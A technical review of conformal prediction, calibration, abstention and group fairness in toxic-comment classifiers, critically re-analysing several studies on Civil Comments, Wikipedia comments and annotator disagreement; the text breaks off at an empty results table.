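When β is above 1/2, every algorithm must make some prediction sets too large and others too small. Even with a perfect threshold, the number of misses in 10,000 comments varies by chance around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. An algorithm that has to keep the total closer to 1,000 than this must offset the chance variation by adjusting the size of its sets. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has β = 1, the strictest case.

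All these methods need the true label after each prediction. According to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), the updates of αₜ depend only on whether each set contained the true label. A moderation site usually has labels only for comments that someone reviewed, which can bias the updates. If moderators review only the comments whose sets contain both labels, the algorithm never records a miss. It keeps raising αₜ and shrinking the sets, even if the automatic decisions are getting worse. To avoid this, the site has to send moderators a random sample of all comments, including those classified with high confidence, and update αₜ only on that sample.

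## Conformal prediction tested on data from one source

Researchers have rarely tested conformal prediction on toxic comments. Villate-Castillo and colleagues found only one example in their review of earlier work, the Detoxify demonstration by Angelopoulos and Bates, and then ran their own test on Civil Comments. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) reports another test, on Wikipedia comments. Each study took its training, calibration and test comments from one dataset, and coverage was close to the target in both, as expected. The studies are more useful for showing which comments conformal prediction leaves undecided and how it handles rare kinds of toxicity.

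### Predicting toxicity and disagreement together

Villate-Castillo and colleagues wanted moderators to see two sorts of comment: those the classifier is unsure about and those people disagree about. To measure disagreement reasonably well, they kept only comments with at least ten raters. This left 388,151 of about 2 million comments, with 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and 38,855 for testing. If a is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, its disagreement is

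d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

The value d is 0 when the raters are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, d is 0.6.

The filter raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%. Most of the remaining comments had a disagreement between 0.4 and 0.8, meaning that 20% to 40% of their raters were in the minority. This is probably because Jigsaw had collected extra ratings for contentious comments. The researchers also removed emojis and restored disguised swear words to their usual spelling, so the classifier wasn't tested on either.

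Their model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with two outputs that share a summary of the comment. One output estimates the probability that the comment is toxic and the other estimates d. The researchers trained three versions of the model. One learns d with cross-entropy, one with squared error, and one by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals and predicting which contains d. For comparison, they also trained a DistilBERT that predicts only toxicity.

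They then applied three conformal methods with a 90% target: ordinary prediction sets, class-conditional sets, and conformal risk control with a limit on missed labels. Risk control adds nothing here because each comment has exactly one true label. The loss is 1 if the set misses that label and 0 otherwise, so risk control sets the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction. The reported results for the two are almost identical.

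A person reviews a comment if its prediction set contains both labels or if the conformal interval for its disagreement extends above a threshold the site chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a comment with an interval from 0.3 to 0.9 would need review.

### How many referrals caught an error

Average coverage was between 0.897 and 0.901 for every version and method. The researchers also measured review efficiency, the classifier's error rate on comments referred for having both labels.

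| Model | F1 score | ECE | Cross-entropy | Review efficiency, ordinary sets | Review efficiency, class-conditional sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0.716 | 0.096 | 0.641 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| With disagreement, cross-entropy | 0.722 | 0.12 | 0.633 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| With disagreement, squared error | 0.725 | 0.12 | 0.637 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| With disagreement, 20 intervals | 0.719 | 0.073 | 0.657 | 0.420 | 0.365 |

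Predicting disagreement helped very little. With ordinary sets, the best version caught 12 more errors per 1,000 referrals than the model that predicts only toxicity, and the other two caught one and three more. The researchers used a fixed random seed and don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so gains this small could disappear with another seed.

The effect on calibration is mixed. Two versions improved the cross-entropy but had a worse ECE, while the version with 20 intervals did the opposite. Villate-Castillo and colleagues take this as a sign that the ECE is unreliable. The models' cross-entropy is also poor, at 0.63 to 0.66. Giving every comment a score of 0.385, the share of toxic comments in the filtered data, would be only slightly worse, at about 0.67. The prediction sets still reached 90% coverage.

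The paper doesn't report what share of comments went to a person, which a site would need to know to plan its staffing, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If the toxicity-only model's precision and recall were equal, its F1 score of 0.716 would mean that it misclassified about 22% of the test comments. Sets with both labels always contain the true one, so the 10% of comments whose sets missed the true label all had single-label sets. The other 12% that the model misclassified went to a person. They made up 41% of the referrals, so about 0.12 / 0.41 = 29% of all comments must have been referred. A recall of 0.6 would lower this estimate to 20%, and a recall of 0.9 would raise it to 43%.

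By this estimate, out of 1,000 comments:

- 290 go to a person, and the classifier was wrong about 120 of them.
- 710 get an automatic decision, and 100 of these decisions are wrong, or 14%.

If moderators never made mistakes, the error rate of the whole system would fall from 22% to 10%. The 10% doesn't depend on the estimate, because when no sets are empty, the errors that remain after perfect review are exactly the comments whose sets missed the true label.

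Class-conditional sets had the same average coverage but would refer about 34% of comments by the same calculation, and fewer of those referrals would catch an error. But the F1 score on the comments decided automatically rose from 0.80 to 0.83. The extra referrals may be worthwhile if ordinary sets miss too many toxic comments, but the study doesn't report coverage within each class.

Sending comments to a person because a model predicts that raters will disagree looks impractical. The narrowest intervals with about 90% coverage averaged 0.63 in width on a scale from 0 to 1, so they give little information about any one comment. With the threshold set to catch 85% of the comments that divided raters, the versions trained with cross-entropy and squared error also flagged between 56% and 65% of the other comments, so more than half of all comments would go to a person. Using one model for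 both tasks instead of two usually made little difference. For example, it lowered one of these false-positive rates from 56.4% to 56.2%.

The classifier's uncertainty is also a weak signal of disagreement among raters. Having both labels in a comment's prediction set correlated at only 0.24 to 0.28 with how much raters disagreed about the comment, and at most about 45% of the comments that divided raters had such a set. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) similarly found that nonconformity scores rose as annotators disagreed more, using four language models and four moderation datasets. They used the scores to compare models with annotators and did not test the coverage of prediction sets.

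### One predictor for each kind of toxicity

Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry used 159,571 Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic. Each comment has one or more of six labels (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, insult, threat and identity hate) or a seventh, "non-toxic", which the researchers added for comments with none of the six. They report that coverage stayed valid, that they could control the size of the prediction sets by adjusting the error rate, and that the system could abstain by returning an empty set. Most of the detail is in Örnbratt's master's thesis, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (2025).

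The language model in both titles is BERT, with a separate sigmoid output for each label. Each label has its own conformal predictor, which sets a threshold using only the calibration comments that have that label. At a 90% target, the predictor for "threat" should therefore include that label for 90% of threats. The target doesn't limit how many harmless comments also get the label.

Örnbratt split the data in two ways to see whether labelled comments are more useful for training or for calibration. One split used 60% for training and 15% for calibration, and the other used 20% for training and 60% for calibration. Both kept the same 10% for testing.

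Using more of the data for training helped more than using it for calibration. BERT predicted all of a comment's labels correctly about 92% of the time with the larger training set and 91% with the smaller one. At an error rate of 1%, the larger training set also led to prediction sets with 0.2 fewer labels on average. The model trained on less data gave some comments all seven labels, including "non-toxic". A larger calibration set could barely improve average coverage, since the smaller one, 15% of the data, already had about 24,000 comments.

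With both splits, coverage closely followed the target for error rates from 0.1% to 50%. Örnbratt counts a set as correct only if it includes every label the comment has. This is a strict test, but most comments have only the label "non-toxic", and the average is 1.11 labels per comment. If each predictor misses its label 10% of the time, the sets miss an average of 0.11 labels per comment, so at most 11% of sets can be incomplete.

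Toxic comments have 2.12 labels on average, so up to 21% of their sets could be incomplete under the same guarantees. Najjar et al. (2025) point out that separate predictors don't account for dependencies between labels. A site can guarantee the whole set by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of labels, but this becomes impractical with many labels. Even with seven, a 10% error rate for the whole set leaves 1.4% for each label. The standard conformal threshold then requires at least 69 calibration comments per label, but the smaller calibration set has only 62 threats.

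### Rare labels

A calibration set with thousands of comments can still have very few with a particular label. To account for this, Örnbratt adds a margin to the error rate ε:

E = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2h))

Here h is the number of calibration comments with the label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the actual error rate is at most E. The table gives the margin in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

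| Label | Comments, 15% for calibration | Margin | Comments, 60% for calibration | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 21,515 | 0.8 | 86,052 | 0.4 |
| Toxic | 2,294 | 2.6 | 9,181 | 1.3 |
| Obscene | 1,263 | 3.4 | 5,140 | 1.7 |
| Insult | 1,200 | 3.5 | 4,740 | 1.8 |
| Severe toxic | 259 | 7.6 | 988 | 3.9 |
| Identity hate | 209 | 8.5 | 830 | 4.2 |
| Threat | 62 | 15.5 | 289 | 7.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the larger calibration sets. In that column, the thesis repeats the margins for the smaller sets, apparently by mistake. Quadrupling the number of comments halves the margin, so the larger calibration set helps the rare labels most.

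Örnbratt concludes that, with 62 example threats, the method can't guarantee an error rate for threats below about 15.5%, a rate that would be hard to justify in content moderation. However, the formula behind this figure is very conservative for small error rates. Suppose a site sets its threshold at the highest nonconformity score among the 62 threats. If more than 4.7% of all threats scored above it, the chance of drawing 62 threats that all scored at or below it would be less than 0.953⁶², or about 5%. The site can therefore be 95% confident that it misses at most 4.7% of threats. With 289 threats, the limit is 1.0%.

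However, a single comment then determines the threshold. If the hardest of the 62 is a veiled threat that BERT scored 0.002, every comment that scores at least 0.002 for "threat" gets the label. The guarantee still holds, but moderators might have to read a huge number of harmless comments to find the few threats.

Rare labels are also hard to test. The test set probably has only about 50 threats, so measured coverage for them could easily be four percentage points too high or too low by chance. BERT's 99.7% accuracy on "threat" isn't informative either, because only about 0.3% of comments are threats and a model that never predicted the label would score about the same.

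Örnbratt suggests automating the common, confident cases and leaving rare or uncertain ones to people. This works for comments the system marks as uncertain, but a threat that BERT confidently labels "non-toxic" would never reach a moderator.

### Why one study gets both labels and the other gets none

On Civil Comments, uncertain comments got both labels. On Wikipedia comments, no prediction set was empty at error rates of 1% and 2%. At 5%, the model with more training data produced empty sets, and at 20% both models produced many.

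Whether the method produces sets with both labels or empty sets depends mainly on how the classifier's accuracy compares with the coverage target. On Civil Comments, the estimated accuracy was 78%, well below the 90% target, so the method produced sets with both labels. On Wikipedia comments, BERT was right about the "non-toxic" label 97% of the time, above a 95% target, so the method produced empty sets.

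With a separate threshold for each class, a comment can also get both labels or neither. Suppose that on contentious comments a site keeps the label "non-toxic" for toxicity scores up to 0.7 and "toxic" for scores of 0.3 or higher. A comment scored 0.5 then gets both labels. On easier data, the site might keep "non-toxic" only up to 0.2 and "toxic" only from 0.4, so a comment scored 0.3 gets neither.

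The difference in accuracy comes largely from the choice of comments, so it is not a fixed property of conformal prediction or of toxicity. Villate-Castillo and colleagues rejected the Wikipedia data because most of its comments have a disagreement between 0 and 0.1, meaning at most 5% of raters were in the minority. Their own filter kept mostly comments that divided people.

This matters for their referral rule, which they acknowledge they didn't test where toxic comments are rare. On such data, ordinary sets with a 90% target would probably contain one label or none, and the rule treats every set without both labels as confident. Comments with empty sets, which are the ones the classifier is least sure about, would then get an automatic decision unless the disagreement rule flagged them. A site should refer comments with empty sets too, and choose its target only after checking the classifier's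 accuracy on its own comments.

### What a random split can show

A random split of one dataset should give coverage near the target, so a result far from the target usually indicates a mistake in the software or the experiment. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the split many times and comparing the average coverage with the target, and they give formulas for how much variation to expect.

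With as many comments as Villate-Castillo and colleagues used, chance should move measured coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points. The coverage of their toxicity sets is consistent with this. But one of their methods for predicting disagreement had a coverage of 79% to 80% instead of 90%, a gap far too large to be chance. The same method produced their largest improvement. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the comments that divided raters, the combined model flagged 43% of the comments that didn't, compared with 79% for two separate models. This improvement is hard to interpret while the intervals' coverage is so far below the guaranteed level.

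The study also used the same validation comments to decide when to stop training and to calibrate the sets. This breaks exchangeability slightly, because the researchers chose the model partly for how well it did on those comments. New comments should then have slightly higher nonconformity scores, which should make coverage slightly too low. Most of the reported values are just below 90%, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

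A random split is more informative about quantities the coverage guarantee does not determine, such as set size, review efficiency and coverage within parts of the data. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each set size. By the estimate above, coverage on Civil Comments would be about 86% for single-label sets.

Repeated splits can also show how much calibration data a method needs. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) reshuffled the calibration and test comments from Civil Comments 100 times. They measured how far coverage was from the target in 16 overlapping groups, defined by the identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Class-conditional prediction came closest to the target with an average of 250 calibration comments per group, but their own method, which adjusts the threshold for each group, did better with more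 than 500. Class-conditional prediction didn't improve with more data, because it has only one threshold per class and can't correct differences between groups within the same class.

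## Groups named in comments, and annotators who disagree

A classifier can be well calibrated on a whole dataset and badly calibrated on part of it. Suppose 1% of comments mention Muslims and score 0.8, but only 60% of them are toxic. This gap adds at most 0.002 to the overall ECE, but a site that removes everything scored 0.8 or higher would wrongly remove 40% of these comments.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) looked for such differences in 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic. Surana trained DistilBERT on 160,000 comments and tested it on 20,000. Most of the test comments (18,217) mention no social group. Eight groups, such as women and Black people, each appear in between 83 and 566 of the rest.

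With ordinary training, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.940, an error rate of 5.35% and an overall ECE of 0.013. The ECE was 0.010 on comments that mention no group, but ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across the eight groups. For every group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Surana concludes that good overall calibration hides unfair treatment of comments about social groups.

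### How much of the gap is noise

The ECE tends to be too high in small samples. It averages absolute differences, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that this happens even when the true error is zero, and that the excess grows with more bins and fewer examples. Surana used 15 bins, so the 83 comments mentioning Jewish people average fewer than six per bin. The bins also have equal widths, which *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found to cause more bias than bins with equal numbers of examples.

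A rough calculation gives the size of the excess. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of toxic comments in a bin still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m) for m comments with an average score of p. Under a normal approximation, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) also uses, the average absolute gap is 0.8 times this. Summed over the bins, the expected ECE from noise alone is at most about

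0.8 × √(B × v / n)

where B is the number of bins, n is the number of comments and v is the average of p(1 − p). For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, v is two thirds of the error rate. Surana's figures imply an error rate of about 24% on comments that mention white people, so v is about 0.16, and noise alone could produce an ECE of 0.8 × √(15 × 0.16 / 276), or about 0.075. The measured value was 0.087.

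The table repeats this for all eight groups. It also includes an estimate for 8 bins, because the paper doesn't specify which version of the ECE it uses. If it bins comments by confidence, which is never below 0.5, only 8 of the 15 bins can contain comments.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Measured ECE | Noise alone, 15 bins | Noise alone, 8 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.081 |
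| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.070 |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Men | 506 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.022 |

Noise alone could therefore produce more than half of the ECE in every group, and nearly all of it in some. The groups could still be miscalibrated, because noise and real miscalibration don't simply add up. A group with a measured ECE of 0.087 and a noise level of 0.075 could still have a true error of about 0.04.

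The confidence intervals don't show whether the group of 83 comments is really less well calibrated than the other 18,217. Surana computed them by resampling the test comments 1,000 times, and an average of absolute gaps stays above zero in every resample, so even a perfectly calibrated group of 83 would probably appear significantly worse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the usual estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

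Surana's intervals do suggest, though, that much of the measured ECE is noise. Resampling adds more noise, so the resampled ECEs would be about 1.4 times the measured ones if those were all noise, and about the same size if they contained none. The midpoints of the intervals correspond to ECEs that are on average 1.3 times the measured ones.

Larger studies give better evidence that some miscalibration is real. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, also trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments, but tested it on about 134,000 comments. They used a version of the ECE that smooths over neighbouring scores instead of binning them, and it was 0.119 in the worst of eight groups.

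They then fitted a correction on other comments, using small decision trees that can split on both the score and the group mentioned. For example, a tree can lower scores above 0.6 for comments that mention Muslims. The correction reduced the worst group's error to 0.025. A correction learned from other comments can't remove chance deviations in the test set, so most of the original error must have been real. But some of it was probably general overconfidence, because the Brier score on all comments also improved, from 0.059 to 0.052.

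In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared group-specific corrections with ordinary ones on nine datasets, including Civil Comments. Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups. Ordinary corrections, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, sometimes worked nearly as well as group-specific ones, although group-specific corrections could help large language and image models. A site should therefore check calibration by group on a large sample before adding a separate correction for each group.

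### Training that favours rare groups

Surana also tried two training methods meant to reduce unfairness. Both divide the comments by group mentioned and by label, so that toxic comments about white people form one category and harmless ones another. Reweighting gives comments in rare categories more weight in training, up to a maximum of 50. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to the categories where the classifier's loss is currently highest.

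| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| ECE, no group mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE, white people mentioned | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Harmless comments about white people scored above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

With ordinary training, a toxic comment that mentions no group outranked a harmless comment about white people 78% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 88% and Group DRO to 87%. But both methods made a toxic comment about white people less likely to outrank a harmless comment that mentions no group. That rate fell from 95% to 83% with reweighting and to 86% with Group DRO.

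Reweighting made calibration within groups much worse, by more than noise would explain. It lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.21 to 0.13 but pushed a few of them close to 1. For example, a comment that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people went from 0.68 to 0.99. A plausible reason is that the network memorises comments with very large weights and becomes overconfident about similar ones.

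Group DRO made the groups more equal, but only because calibration became poor for all of them. This may reflect the training run more than the method. Surana had to reduce the rate at which the weights change, and comments that mention no group still ended up with 83% of the total weight. The reported overall ECE is also higher than the weighted average of the ECEs of its parts, about 0.12, which is mathematically impossible.

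Temperature scaling changed nothing, because the best temperature was 1.0 for all three models. The ordinary model needed little correction overall, and the reweighted model's errors were concentrated in certain groups. The result for Group DRO is more surprising, but Surana reports that this method shifted the scores of harmless comments upward, which a temperature can't undo. Platt scaling might have corrected the shift, but Surana didn't test it. Separate thresholds for each group hardly helped either. For the ordinary model, they reduced the excess error rate on comments about white people from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points and increased it on comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2.

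### Who benefits from abstention

If the ordinary classifier abstains on the comments it is least confident about, its overall error rate falls quickly. The table gives this rate and the excess error rate for comments that mention each of two groups, relative to comments that mention no group.

| Comments decided | Overall error rate | Excess, white people mentioned | Excess, women mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
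| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 0.1 points |

Surana reports that, with all three training methods, the error rate on comments about white people stayed at 14% or higher however much the classifier abstained. The excess of 11.4 points implies a slightly lower rate of about 12% at 70%. Either way, site operators who looked only at the overall error rate would think their automatic decisions were almost always right.

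Surana attributes the remaining errors to harmless comments that the classifier confidently calls toxic, citing examples scored between 0.65 and 0.91. This explanation doesn't work if one confidence cut-off applies to all comments. The comments set aside as the share kept falls from 80% to 70% have an error rate of about 5%, so the cut-off must be near 0.95. Only 0.5% of harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9, so most of the remaining errors would have to be toxic comments with scores near 0. If Surana instead kept the most confident 70% within each group, the cut-off for comments about white people would be lower and the explanation could be right. It matters which kind of error is more common, because the classifier could be removing harmless speech or leaving abuse online.

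Jones, Sagawa and colleagues had already reported this pattern in 2020, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested abstention on five datasets, including 448,000 comments from Civil Comments, which they divided by label and by whether the comment mentions Christianity. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the classifier abstained more. On Civil Comments, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

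They explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, made negative when the classifier is wrong. Confidence here is zero at a score of 0.5, so abstention removes the comments with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, abstention raises accuracy on that group when the classifier is right about most of it and lowers accuracy when the classifier is wrong about most of it. In the second case the curve is centred below zero, so confident errors outnumber confident correct decisions.

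Even a group that benefits can fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared the classifier with a hypothetical system that makes as many correct and as many wrong decisions but spreads them over the groups at random. To help the worst-performing group at least as much as this system does, the classifier must give that group's comments scores very close to 0.5 more often, in proportion to the group's error rate. In Surana's data, the error rate is about 24% on comments about white people and 5% on the others, so such scores would have to be about five times as common among comments about white people as among the others.

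The two studies disagree about Group DRO. In Surana's test of it, the error rate rose as the classifier abstained more. Jones and colleagues found that Group DRO made accuracy more equal across groups, and that abstention then consistently improved accuracy for the worst group. They used only four categories in Civil Comments and had far more comments, whereas Surana had many small categories and a model that was poorly calibrated everywhere. The earlier result, from Jones and colleagues, is better evidence about the method, and Surana's shows that it can fail when groups are small.

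Surana also applied the ordinary classifier, without further training, to 1,924 social media posts from the HateXplain dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to guessing. But the two datasets define toxicity differently. HateXplain's annotators label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and Surana counted only hate speech as toxic. A classifier trained to find rude comments was therefore marked wrong whenever it flagged a post labelled offensive. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) instead combines hate speech and offensive posts into one class, which would make many of those flags correct.

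### What a score means when annotators split

Calibration also depends on whether a score should match the majority label or the share of annotators who object, and researchers disagree about which to use.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that classifiers should predict the share of annotators who choose each label. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built an ideal classifier that outputs the exact shares of human votes. Its top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real network similar to BERT.

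Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Some predictions that had matched the votes well became worse. A low ECE against majority labels doesn't mean that a model predicts how people will disagree. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary data, because ChaosNLI uses only sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

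This argument doesn't show that the ECE is wrong in general, because calibration depends on the outcome being predicted. The ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated if the outcome is the vote of one annotator chosen at random, and looks miscalibrated only when the outcome is the majority label.

The case for majority labels assumes that a comment has a correct label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. According to *Express Your Doubts* (2025), the share of votes then underestimates the probability that the majority is right. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct label. A majority of 11 annotators is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so a score of 0.6 would be too cautious. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), vote shares can serve as probabilities of being correct only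 if answers that receive 60% of the votes, for example, are correct 60% of the time.

Whether this idea fits toxicity depends on what annotators are asked. If a site has a written rule against publishing home addresses, most disagreement probably comes from carelessness or misreading, and a majority vote removes much of it. Annotators for Civil Comments judged whether a comment would make someone want to leave a conversation. People differ on this, so a 60–40 split reflects real disagreement. Adding annotators would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

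Most datasets also have too few votes per comment to estimate vote shares precisely. With four annotators, the observed share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and if half of all people object to a comment, the share's standard error is 0.25. Khurana and colleagues trained a large version of RoBERTa on about 42,000 posts from two hate speech datasets, most with three to five annotators each. Compared with training on majority labels, training on the votes improved the ECE and Brier score only slightly and didn't change the F1 score much. The model was still highly confident about many posts that annotators disagreed on.

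To try to make up for the shortage of votes, they then trained a small model of each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. Together these models predict how a crowd would vote, and the classifier abstains when its own probabilities differ too much from that prediction. For hate speech, this worked about as well as abstaining when the classifier's confidence was low. It worked clearly better for sentence pairs, where the researchers could train on examples with 100 votes each.

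But majority labels are still unreliable when there are few votes, since one different annotator can flip a close case, and the label doesn't show that the vote was close. Vote shares also keep information that a site can use later. For example, if 70% of people object to a comment and votes are independent, the chance that at least two of three moderators object is 78%.

A site should calibrate against the outcome it needs to predict. That is the panel's decision if a panel of moderators enforces the rule, or the share of annotators who vote that a comment is toxic if the site is estimating how many readers the comment will upset.

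### Calibrating against human votes

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much it matters whether a model's temperature is chosen using ordinary single labels or human votes. The study used ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with an average of 51 labels each, but no toxicity data. For every model, Dogah chose one temperature each way, then compared the resulting probabilities with the votes on held-out examples.

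The temperature chosen from single labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine tests, by only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. The table gives the results for the sentence pairs, which come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The ECE values are measured against majority labels and the Brier scores against the votes.

| Model and source | Accuracy | ECE, single labels | ECE, votes | Brier score, single labels | Brier score, votes |
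|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 75% | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 71% | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 53% | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 50% | 0.241 | 0.041 | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 53% | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 52% | 0.149 | 0.054 | 0.232 | 0.158 |

Some of this difference comes from the design. Dogah chose the second temperature by minimising the same Brier score used in the comparison, on examples from the same dataset as the test, so that temperature was likely to score better.

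The comparison also mixes the effect of the labels with that of a distribution shift, because Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on ordinary sentence pairs, while ChaosNLI contains unusually ambiguous ones. This shift probably explains the results in the ECE columns. If the kind of label were the only difference, the temperature chosen from single labels should give the better ECE against majority labels, but it does so for only one of the six models.

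Dogah also reports that the difference grows with model size for photographs and SNLI pairs, but the larger models were also less accurate on the SNLI pairs. Dogah considers the MNLI results inconclusive on this point because accuracy was only 50–53%, and the largest SNLI model was no more accurate.

The main result still goes in the direction theory predicts, and that direction should hold for toxicity. In the earlier example, when 70% of people object to a comment, a strict majority of ten annotators objects 85% of the time. A classifier calibrated against majority labels should therefore score such comments 0.85. A site would need a further temperature of about 2 to turn this score into the vote share of 0.70. In Dogah's tests with sentence pairs, the temperature chosen from votes was 2.2 to 3.5 times the one chosen from single labels.

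### Whose votes count

The share of annotators who vote a comment toxic also depends on who the annotators are. If a comment upsets 80% of women and 40% of men, a score of 0.6 is accurate for an equal mix of the two but not for either group alone.

*Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well eight hate speech classifiers and three general language models fit the judgements of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. It used two datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 44,671 messages with about three annotations each, and CREHate has 1,580 with about 27 each.

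They describe their method as conformal prediction, but it produces no prediction sets and they don't test coverage. They use the Brier score as a nonconformity score. For each annotation, they calculate the score against the annotator's own label and subtract the score against the majority label. With two labels, the calculation is simple. If the model gives a message a score of p, the annotator says "toxic" and the majority says "non-toxic", the difference is

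(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

For a score of 0.7, the difference is −0.4, so the model fits the annotator better than it fits the majority. If the annotator agrees with the majority, the difference is always zero.

The researchers then sort the differences into negative, zero and positive, and measure how far each group's mix is from the mix for all annotations. They call this distance the uncertainty divergence. The table gives the values for one classifier, HateBERT, multiplied by 1,000.

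| Annotators | SBIC | CREHate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| White women | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Non-white men | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| Non-white women | 4.5 | 1.6 |

On SBIC, most models had much higher divergences for non-white annotators, while F1 scores differed little between groups. For example, HateBERT's F1 score for each group was within 0.006 of its score on all annotations. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that measuring uncertainty reveals a bias against non-white people that accuracy measures do not show.

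The evidence for this is weak. On CREHate, most models had their lowest divergence for non-white men, which doesn't fit a general bias against non-white annotators. The measure also hardly uses the models' uncertainty. With two labels, the sign of 1 − 2p depends only on whether the score is above or below 0.5, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same result. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often annotators disagree with the majority and which side the model's predicted label takes.

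Group size also affects this divergence. If two groups differ, and one provides 90% of the annotations and the other 10%, the overall mix is nine times closer to the larger group. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the smaller group's value would be about 81 times the larger group's even if the model treated both equally. A fairer comparison would measure each group against the others or use equal numbers of annotations from each.

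A more direct test would check calibration separately for each group of annotators. It would compare how often non-white women and white men call messages scored around 0.8 toxic. A conformal version would calibrate prediction sets on everyone's labels and then measure how often the sets contain each group's labels. CREHate is better suited to this than SBIC because many people judged each message, but it has only 1,580 messages to divide into bins.

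## Tests on data from another source

Most of the studies so far trained and tested a classifier on comments from one dataset, but a site that adopts a ready-made classifier applies it to comments the classifier's developers never saw. The HateXplain test in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* was closer to this situation, but it changed the definition of toxicity as well as the source of the comments.

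Kivlichan and colleagues designed their 2021 benchmark, CoToMoD, to imitate this situation. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments, tested it on other Wikipedia comments, and then tested it, without further training, on Civil Comments, which contain more new words and disguised spellings.

### Better and worse at the same time

Besides the usual measures, the benchmark tests how well a classifier's uncertainty ranks its errors. It treats wrong predictions as the positive class and uses the uncertainty, p(1 − p), as the score. The AUROC for this task is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the share of errors among the most uncertain comments, averaged as the list of comments is extended to include every error.

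The table gives the results for the plain model, which uses BERT's raw probabilities, averaged over ten training runs.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Civil Comments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
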